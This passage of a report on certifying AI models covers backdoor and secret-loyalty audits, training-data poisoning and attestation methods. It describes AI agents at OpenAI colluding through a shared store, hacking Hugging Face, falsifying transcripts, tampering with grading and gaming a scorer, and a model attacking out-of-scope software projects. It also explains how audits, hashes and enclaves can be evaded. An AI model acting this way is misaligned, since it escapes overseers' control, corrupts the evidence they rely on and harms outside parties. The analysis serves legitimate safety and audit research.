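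The cryptography adds little time. After the initial setup, retrieving one answer took about a thousandth of a second from a database of 128 kibibytes and 3.6 seconds from one of 8 gibibytes. The provider must also run its model on every candidate, which takes little computation for loan decisions but could take a lot for a language model that performs long tasks.

The audit assumes that the candidates resemble real customers and that the auditor has canaries whose answers come from the real service. Even if the auditor hides the sample, the provider knows the whole candidate set and can answer all of it with a fairer model. To guard against this, the auditor would need the canaries, a second source, or hardware that attests which model ran.

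### A loyalty that the developer does not know about

None of these methods finds a backdoor that an insider has planted in an honest company's model. The altered model gives auditors and customers the same answers to the same questions, but auditors don't know which question triggers the backdoor.

For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a test case by fine-tuning three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit that politician, the model was meant to encourage the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise it was meant to behave as an ordinary assistant. The training data contained 60,237 artificial conversations. Some showed the loyal behaviour, and in others the model refused because the user held different views or another politician would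 benefit.

The loyalty appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of new conversations that met the condition in the three models. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that did not meet the condition and 1% of those about other politicians. The refusals in the training data kept the loyalty this narrow. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them showed it in 22% of conversations that did not meet the condition.

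The researchers then tried five black-box techniques with fixed prompts. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, started its reply or its private reasoning for it, gave it text to continue outside the chat format, or had it write the user's side of a conversation. They varied how much the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| A hidden objective is possible | 0% |
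| A secret loyalty is possible | 0% |
| The condition that activates it | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |

Each rate comes from 30 responses, so a single zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. But each row of zeros combines 450 responses, which makes an average rate above 1% unlikely.

Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model, did no better until the researchers gave it both the politician's identity and the condition. It then activated the loyalty in 40% to 50% of the 20 audits run on each model. These rates are hard to interpret because the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before the loyalty training.

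Controls help an auditor who already suspects a particular politician. When the researchers told the auditor everything and used the fixed prompts on the 7-billion-parameter model, the detection rate was 18% for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others. Without a suspect, the auditor would have to try every combination of politician and condition. With 50 of each and 20 audits per combination, that would take 50,000 audits.

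The attack has limits too. The loyalty was much harder to install than an ordinary backdoor. A backdoor that produced a fixed sentence in response to a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full dataset to reach 70%. Petri also activated the loyalty less reliably than the test conversations did, so it may not work reliably with real users. Lamerton and Roger controlled the fine-tuning, which an insider could do but an ordinary data supplier could not.

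### Screening the data for hidden loyalties

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on mixtures of the loyalty examples and ordinary conversations. They had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how worrying each conversation was from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Activation of the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 that were poisoned |
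|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

This result is useful to a developer who has kept the data, because one correct alert could start an investigation. But the counts are small, and they measure how many alerts were correct, not how much of the poison the monitor found. A sample of 100 conversations would contain about 12 poisoned ones at the highest poisoning share and three at the lowest, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations.

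Sampling would almost certainly miss the pretraining attack of Souly and colleagues. With 250 poisoned documents among about 155 million, a sample of 100 has roughly a 0.016% chance of containing one. The developer would have to screen every document and then deal with the false alarms. The loyalty data were also easy to recognise because they openly encouraged political violence. Lamerton and Roger cite newer methods that pass on a trait through data that look harmless, which could defeat this kind of monitor.

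### Blind tests with access to the model's internals

Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, but suggest these may succeed where questioning failed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two blind exercises from 2025 in which people looked for behaviours that other researchers had planted. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Some of the evidence came from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. In the other exercise, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests.

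Human teams are scarce and cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained further not to reveal it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses each time, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

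With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool in which a helper model wrote varied texts for the target to continue. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

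Some gains were larger than these averages suggest. Using chat, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts. It succeeded eight times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

The results reflect the agent's abilities as much as the value of white-box access. In one case, the model's planted behaviour was to write programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The internal features gave the agent a relevant clue by pointing to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but it asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the agent matters as much as the tool itself, though they say this may change as agents become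 more capable. Their agent was a small model even by 2025 standards.

The black-box success rates look much higher than the zero rates in Lamerton and Roger, mainly because many of the AuditBench behaviours appear in ordinary conversation. Constant flattery of the user shows up in almost any exchange, whereas a loyalty that depends on a particular politician and a user with particular views appears only when a conversation includes both.

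A more recent test suggests that some planted behaviours were too weak to be fair targets. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 AuditBench models showed their planted behaviours in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unaltered model. Only seven did. The paper's new method, which fine-tunes a limited part of the suspect model, worked on all seven. This is a strong result on clear cases, but it gives no success rate for fainter behaviours, which an attacker might prefer.

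### How planted cases may differ from real attacks

Researchers usually create test models by fine-tuning a finished model on a small, concentrated dataset, which leaves traces that white-box tools can easily read. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects what these tools can read. They trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. When they applied four white-box methods, some versions were still far easier to read than others.

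Models were often harder to interpret when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the data of an ordinary training stage, or had trained a fresh model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. The usual test cases add the quirk through late, concentrated fine-tuning, which resembles what an intruder might do to a finished model. A data supplier's poison enters with the ordinary data, so these test cases probably overstate the chance of catching a supplier. An insider who knows about these results could make a backdoor harder to find by training a fresh model on the answers of a backdoored one.

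*AuditBench* has the same weakness, which Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge and tried to reduce by varying the training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a realistic test model should show the planted behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities, and otherwise look normal in its answers and internal activity. Its survey found that earlier studies had measured only some of these properties. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether tools that help with planted behaviours help equally with those that arise naturally.

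Certifiers also face a harder task than the participants in these exercises, who know that every model contains something to find. A certifier needs to know how often an audit would wrongly flag a clean model, and *AuditBench* cannot measure this because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. Real attackers can also test their own models with the published audit tools and release only a version that passes. Even an auditor with every weight and a much better tool would find nothing in the kinds of network covered by the cryptographic proofs.

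## Recorded attacks on development and evaluation systems

Unlike the experiments described so far, which researchers ran under conditions they chose, incident reports show what has happened to working systems. The record is short and includes only attacks that somebody noticed and made public, so it leaves out well-hidden backdoors. Nobody knows how many development pipelines attackers have tried to subvert, so the known cases cannot be used to calculate how often attacks occur or succeed. None of the cases below involved an AI system that held a formal certificate. The nearest precedent for that is still Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which the company used ordinary software to cheat the official test.

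### Attacks by people

In December 2024 an outside intruder got into the release process of Ultralytics, a popular open-source package for training image-recognition models. The source code on the project's public page was clean, but the releases that users installed contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on their computers. A user noticed that the published package differed from the source code, and the bad releases were removed. The intruder apparently wanted only computing time. The same access would have let the intruder alter training code on every machine that installed the release, and a developer who had reviewed the source code would have found nothing wrong. Thompson had warned forty years earlier that reviewing source code can miss malicious code in the program built from it.

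In the best-known insider case, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied that the sabotage had affected its commercial products and said reports of damage to a run on 8,000 graphics chips were exaggerated. ByteDance gave no technical account of what the intern had changed, so outsiders have only the company's word for both the sabotage and its limits. The case shows that a junior employee can have enough access to interfere with training. It provides little evidence about backdoors, which are meant to stay hidden, because sabotage that spoils a training run attracts attention.

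The evidence is weakest for attacks in which somebody planted text in public and a developer then trained on it. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) claims that this happened to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a researcher who publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. His public code repository held jailbreaks for more than 25 models. A user who told R1 to look up what Pliny had written about "liberating" models, and then to liberate itself, got answers that R1 would normally refuse. This worked without an internet connection, and the post concludes that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks from the repository during training.

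That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The post does not examine R1's training data, and it reports no control test, such as running the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. The prompt openly asks the model to drop its rules, so if R1 had done so just as readily with the invented name, the repository would not have been the reason. DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone can still run this test. Even if the name mattered, R1 could have learned from news stories and social media that Pliny gets models to break their rules. One of the post's two authors owns the repository, and the company that published the post sells AI security products.

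The same researcher described using a different route for a similar trick on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes him as saying that the trick used the model's search tool to fetch "custom protocols I seeded into the internet months ago". In that case the model read the planted text while answering, so the text need not have been in its training data.

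Banerjee and Aarne nonetheless state as fact that he "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", and they cite only the post. R1 quite likely trained on some of his text, because developers collect public code repositories in bulk, but whether that text caused the behaviour is an open question. The laboratory result that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor makes the story more plausible, but it isn't evidence about R1.

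### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

Far more is known about an attack that no person ordered. In July 2026, AI models under evaluation at OpenAI attacked the evaluation, then attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to learn more about how the evaluation worked. OpenAI published a technical report in August. The fullest account of the models' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

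The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw that it must exploit to break in and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

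OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without access to the open internet. But the agents all installed software from one shared internal store, and they found they could leave messages for one another there. They later used the store to reach the internet.

Broken tasks contributed heavily to this. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. The agents that began looking for a way to cheat had usually been given one of these tasks, and the first post on the main message board, late on 8 July, was a request for help with one. Agents had been leaving requests for help since at least May, when one in training needed a file it could not reach and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

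Within hours of that first message in July, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so submitting a calculated one would have earned full marks. Many agents held back because they had read the benchmark's published paper and expected a model to also read each transcript and reject flags obtained the wrong way, but OpenAI had not set up this second check.

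Much of what the agents did next was meant to deceive this imaginary scorer. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, including work on replacing the target programs, falsifying transcripts and tampering with the grading. Some agents with little budget left ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results.

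The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, running commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloading four private code repositories. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, mostly because it seemed useful to the group. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* notes that OpenAI's first account, on 21 July, gave a simpler motive, that the models were trying to get the test solutions.

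### What the agents altered

A transcript records an agent's reasoning, the commands it issues and their output. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found falsified entries in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. The agent had interfered with the system that executes commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The falsifications were small and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The investigators looked for cases where an agent had used this method to fake a substantial result and found none.

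The 7% figure is probably too low for the transcripts the investigators examined, because their automated search missed some falsified entries, including some by the agent that had started the message board. The figure is also not an estimate for the whole evaluation, because the investigators looked at agents that had come across the board, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched had not.

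OpenAI gave a milder account. According to the journalists Satter and Seetharaman, it said that agents had tried to hide cheating from automated evaluation systems but that the tampering did not affect the records those systems reviewed. Both accounts may be right, because no automated system was reading ExploitGym transcripts to decide the scores, so false entries in the transcripts could not have misled such a system. In an evaluation that did rely on transcripts, the same entries might have affected the scores.

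Storing the log out of an agent's reach was only a partial defence. Some agents edited log files inside their own computing environments, which did not affect the transcripts because those came from elsewhere. However, agents did get false entries into the transcripts by changing what the logging system received. Most of the evidence of falsification came from the rest of the transcript, which showed the agents preparing the false entries and openly discussing their plans in their reasoning. An auditor who received only the commands and outputs would have had much less evidence.

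Gaps in the record are harder to interpret. Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its environment had restarted. Some agents tried to cause restarts to erase evidence that they had seen a flag. The investigators think these attempts failed, but a successful one would have left a gap much like the accidental ones.

Agents also tampered with test materials. From 9 July, one agent worked on replacing a trusted component of a related benchmark in the shared store with its own software. Anyone who requested the component could then have received the agent's version, which would have let the agent complete its task easily. This was a package compromise like the one at Ultralytics, except that the attacker was the system under test. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any run had used the altered component.

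The most serious changes came after the period that the outside investigators covered. On 19 July, agents built on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the store. They used it to regain administrator access, then took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. According to OpenAI's later account of that day, quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), five agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

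Changing the settings is worse for a certifier than falsifying a transcript, because one change can affect every later run while each run's log stays accurate. Stolen grading code has a more lasting effect, because a developer can restore a setting but can't be sure the scorer still measures what it used to once a model has seen how it works.

### Scores and logs as evidence

A score or log is evidence about a system only if that system cannot write to it. From the first evening, the agents in ExploitGym could calculate the right answers, so an agent could have scored perfectly on a task without any hacking skill. Wijk and colleagues did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, and many agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, probably because something outside the evaluation shut them down. It is therefore unclear how many of the scores were false.

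The messages also made the statistics less reliable. A certifier who observes 10,000 runs without a failure can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but the usual calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which they are not when agents share discoveries. Once one agent has found a way to cheat, hundreds of others can use it, so 10,000 results may contain little more information than a few, and a table of scores would not show this.

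The capability estimate could have been too high because some agents knew the flags, or too low because some spent their budgets on the message board or wrecked their own tasks to help others. Individual scores could have been low even though the group was doing things that none of its members could have done alone. For a safety certificate, understating what the model can do is the more dangerous error.

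### How OpenAI found out

Several warnings came before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool reported suspicious network activity. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic to the store that it failed, and an investigation then found that someone had gained administrator access to it.

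OpenAI then replaced the store, which erased the messages, and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. The agents had a new message board running the next day.

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI connected the two events only on 20 July, after another security alert led its staff to files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced in response to the breach.

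The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came from network activity, the failure of the store and unusual account activity. None came from the scores or transcripts, the evidence a certifier would normally receive. The test results alone would have given a certifier no reason for suspicion, but asking OpenAI for the security alerts from the same weeks would have revealed good reason to investigate.

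### Limits of the investigation

The independent investigation was unusually open for the field, but it was short and narrow. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not assess the events of 19 July. Almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The terms also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how far the agents had got into other systems, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

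OpenAI supplied all the data, and the investigators could not query the main model. To check that the data was complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also knew that agents had exchanged messages elsewhere, but they believe these were a small minority.

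Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, even though agents based on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies in the model's analysis but are not confident that they would have caught any. Auditors who use one AI model to examine another face the same difficulty, and it is worse when both models come from the same developer.

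Redwood Research reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and were mainly trying to deceive the scorer. This conclusion is uncertain because it came from an automated search of the transcripts, and the investigators themselves worry that the AI models they used to read them were too charitable. The difference between deceiving humans and deceiving the scorer also matters less for a certificate than it might seem, since a false transcript misleads a human reader whether or not the agent meant it to.

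OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they made some editing decisions because they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These disclosures make the report more credible, but they also show how much such an investigation depends on the goodwill of the company under investigation.

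### Simulated attacks on open-source software

In 2026, models from more than one developer have attacked outside targets during hacking tests, including in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute then designed an experiment to measure how readily models do this. The attack it tests for, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), is an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project that the test's instructions do not cover. Other developers install such projects, so an attack that began in one company's evaluation could reach another company's pipeline.

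The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Each scenario gave the model a hard hacking task and a list of permitted targets, and most began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The instructions did not suggest attacking open-source projects. Internet access seemed to be available by accident, but other language models simulated everything the model interacted with, including the projects' maintainers, so no real project was at risk.

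GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended only because the model ran out of steps while trying to create a false identity, so longer runs might have given higher figures.

Clarifying the instructions with one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," reduced attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The researchers tested this change on the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks in early testing. With so few runs, the true rate after the change could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 20%.

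In the same ten scenarios, before the change, GPT-6 Astra requested permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply it received was an automated message, standard in such tests, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this message as permission, sometimes after writing in its reasoning that no human had sent it. Test designers can at least fix this part of the problem by changing the automated reply to a refusal.

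The results do not predict how often the released product would attack anyone. The researchers had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block hacking, which would probably have stopped much of the behaviour. GPT-6 Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and sometimes gave this as its reason for going ahead with an attack. Souly and colleagues accept that such suspicions may explain part of the increase over earlier models. They still find the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets that it had described as probably real. Some of its grounds for suspicion were also false. For example, it once called a string fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, when the string did have 64.

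## Tests of methods that tie a certificate to the deployed model

When agents at OpenAI changed evaluation settings, the log of every later run could have been accurate even though the test had been altered. Cryptographic records can expose such changes and show whether the network in a car is the one that passed the test. Some of these methods are decades old and need little computation, while others are research prototypes that need many times as much computation as running the model.

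### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

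A hash shows that two copies of a file match, but not who produced them. The producer therefore signs the hash with a private key. A provenance record links many signed hashes, so that a reader can trace a model back to its data and code. Stokes, England and Kane, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, describe a system of this kind called VAMP:

1. The creator of a dataset hashes the data and labels, puts the hashes in a short description called a manifest, and signs it.
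2. The suppliers of the training software do the same for their code and packages.
3. Before training, the developer checks every signature and recalculates every hash.
4. After training, the developer hashes the weights and signs a manifest that refers back to the data and software.
5. Before using the model, the user checks the weights against that manifest.

VAMP also records the manifests in a public ledger, so nobody can change one later without being detected. A certifier could extend the chain with a signed test report containing the hashes of the weights, the test set and the scorer.

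Suppose the carmaker's record lists the hash 7c1e for the training images, 03b8 for the training code and a94f for the compiled network (real hashes are much longer). The test report gives the accuracy of network a94f. After the test, an intruder replaces the compiled network with one that classifies a stop sign with a white square on it as a speed limit sign. When the car loads the new file, it calculates the hash 5d20 instead of a94f and does not run the network. The intruder could change the record to 5d20, but then the carmaker's signature would no longer match the record.

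An insider who can use the private key can get around this protection by signing the malicious network, although the ledger would then show two records for one version. If the car checks the file only at startup, an attacker can overwrite weights in its memory afterwards.

### A faithfully signed model with a backdoor

Now suppose the data supplier adds the mislabelled stop signs before hashing the dataset. The hash 7c1e then matches the poisoned images, so the developer's check passes. The developer trains on those images and signs the result. The car has the backdoor even though every hash matches and every statement in the record is true.

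Stokes and colleagues write that a system's integrity is assured once hashes have authenticated its data, software and model. This is true of changes made after the creator signs, but hashes don't detect poison that was already in the data. Hashing would still stop some of the cheap attacks on web data. If the author of a list of image addresses had stored a hash of each image, someone who later took over an expired address could not swap the image unnoticed. The record also helps after poison is discovered, because an investigator can use it to find every model trained on the bad dataset.

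### A gate that checks claims before admitting a model

Because records help only if somebody checks them, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that every outside model, dataset or software package must pass before a company trains or deploys with it. Suppliers attach signed claims to the file's hash, so the claims can't be moved to a different file. The claims cover training (such as the data, code, settings and software versions) and the release (such as the file format, any embedded code, malware scan results and the permissions the model needs).

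The gate then allows, blocks or quarantines the file and records the reasons. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a file format that can run code as it loads. The gate scans the file, quarantines it and lists what the supplier would have to fix. If the company also has a tool for loading models in isolation, and the model tries to contact an outside server while loaded there, the gate blocks it.

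Many suppliers sign nothing, so the gate does not require proof of every claim. It checks signatures where they exist and treats the remaining files more cautiously. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

The paper describes a design and reports no measurements, only a plan to test the gate on compromised packages, malicious files and backdoored models. Coverage will be measured as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score, though Tan and colleagues also plan to count false alarms on clean files. The backdoored models in the plan will arrive with insufficient provenance, which gives the gate a reason to stop them. The plan does not include the harder case of a backdoored model with complete and accurate records.

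### Running the audit inside protected hardware

A signature on a test report shows who vouches for the score, but a dishonest developer can sign a false report. Protected hardware offers evidence that the test ran. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change what runs there. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that an enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted.

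*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to run safety tests when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. The enclave first attests that it is running a published program. After checking that attestation, the developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the result with the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. Customers later use the model through another enclave, which loads only a model whose hash matches that of the audited model. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

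The design has six security goals. Outsiders should be able to verify the model, the version of the audit and the source of each reply. The weights and the test data should stay secret, anyone should be able to inspect and rebuild the enclave's program, and no data should remain between sessions. If it works, the developer cannot train on the secret questions or give customers a different model from the one the auditor saw. An oblivious audit, by contrast, hides only which answers the auditor will use.

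The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The researchers quantised the weights to 4 bits because memory was limited. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: the MMLU exam, a summarising task and ToxicChat, which tests for toxic replies.

| | Enclave, 4-bit | Same processor type without enclave, 4-bit | Graphics card, 16-bit |
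|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At Schnabl and colleagues' prices, using a processor with an enclave costs about 48 times as much as using a graphics card. The figure they give, 21.7 times, is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubles the price, and the rest of the increase comes from using a processor instead of a graphics card. They expect a version on graphics cards that support enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use, but have not built one. At 1.84 tokens per second, the prototype would take more than six days to process a million tokens, so it suits short questions but not long agent transcripts.

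One part of the design conflicts with the research on quantisation. If the full model is too large for the enclave, the developer can have an enclave quantise it, attest that the small version came from the large one, and have only the small version audited. Schnabl and colleagues treat that audit as a valid approximation for the full model. An attacker could build a full model whose harmful behaviour disappears when it is quantised, and the attestations of the quantisation and the audit would both still be true. In the earlier rounding example, a network answers "speed limit" if the weights of two connections add up to more than 0.35, and quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. Weights of 0.24 and 0.14 total 0.38, so the full network misreads a stop sign with a clear white square. They round to 0.2 and 0.1, which total 0.3, so the audited version never does.

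An attested score also has the same limits as any other score. It proves that the model got 51.4% on these questions, but a backdoor with a rare trigger would not have changed that score.

### Physical attacks on protected hardware

The scheme requires trust in the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. But the model and the tests then pass through all of those systems, and any one of them can leak both if it is compromised.

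In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology broke several such systems with an attack called *TEE.fail*. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker places a device between a computer's processor and its memory and records the traffic. This traffic is encrypted, but according to SC Media, Intel and AMD use a deterministic method, so the same data in the same place always look the same when encrypted. The researchers used these patterns to extract secret keys. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that some of the keys came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted.

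Some of these were attestation keys, which the chip uses to sign its statements. Anyone who has one can sign an attestation for a test that never ran. The attack also affects Nvidia's graphics cards, because their protection relies on the Intel and AMD enclaves. The researchers used stolen keys to run AI programs outside any enclave while making them appear to run inside one. SecurityWeek notes that two similar attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

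These attacks do not show that the Attestable Audits prototype is broken, because it runs on Amazon's Nitro and the reports name only Intel, AMD and Nvidia. However, Schnabl and colleagues name Intel's and AMD's latest enclaves and Nvidia's H100 as platforms for later versions. They also say the design should withstand attackers with physical access, and they rely on memory encryption to stop them.

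The attacker needs physical access and, according to Schneier on Security, control of the operating system's kernel. Both are hard for a remote intruder to get, but a developer that owns its data centre can get them easily. Protected hardware is therefore weakest against a dishonest developer, the attacker a certifier most needs it to stop. An attestation is better evidence if the machine is in a building the developer cannot enter.

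### Repeating a conversion or a training run

A hash cannot link the trained weights to the compiled network, because conversion changes the file and so its hash. If the build is reproducible, the auditor can instead repeat the conversion and compare the hash of the result with that of the deployed network. If both are a94f, this rules out tampering confined to the compiler on the carmaker's machine.

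However, the carmaker and the auditor may both have the same tampered compiler, as in Thompson's attack. In the 2000s, David Wheeler developed a check for this called diverse double-compiling. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should match it bit for bit. The check misses tampering only if the unrelated compiler contains a matching attack.

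Repeating a training run exactly is much harder, because a graphics card may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change how the results are rounded. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so tiny rounding differences can grow. Developers can force a fixed order, which slows training somewhat, but another type of card may still round differently. In 2024 Megha Srivastava and colleagues addressed this by training at higher precision than needed, rounding at each step, and recording which way they had rounded the close cases. An auditor with a different card could then round those cases the same way. They reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia card, for networks with up to about 117 million parameters.

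If training can't be reproduced exactly, an auditor has to accept approximate matches. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the settings and a list of the examples used. To save work, the auditor checks only some intervals, starting each time from a saved checkpoint, repeating the recorded steps and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. The two match if the distance between their weights is below a tolerance that allows for rounding.

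Attackers soon found ways to forge such logs. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, and an attacker has a backdoored model whose weights are a distance of 10 from a random starting point. The attacker writes a log of 2,000 checkpoints along the straight line between the two, each 0.005 from the last, and records data or settings with which training would barely move the weights. When the auditor repeats any interval, the weights stay near where they started, about 0.005 from the next checkpoint and within the tolerance. Every interval passes, although the logged training never happened. Rui Zhang and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2022, using slightly altered training examples to keep the steps small. Requiring the checkpoints to match exactly would remove the margin that this forgery exploits.

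Checking only a sample of training intervals can also miss tampering. If an insider tampers with one interval out of 1,000 and the auditor repeats ten at random, the auditor has a 1% chance of finding it. For a model that cost millions to train, repeating every interval would cost about as much again.

### Proofs that reveal neither data nor weights

To repeat a training run, the auditor needs the data and the weights, which many developers will not share. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show the auditor that the calculation is correct without revealing anything else. The developer expresses the calculation as a long list of equations, commits to all the intermediate numbers, and proves that randomly chosen combinations of the equations hold. A false step breaks at least one equation, and a random combination will almost certainly reveal it.

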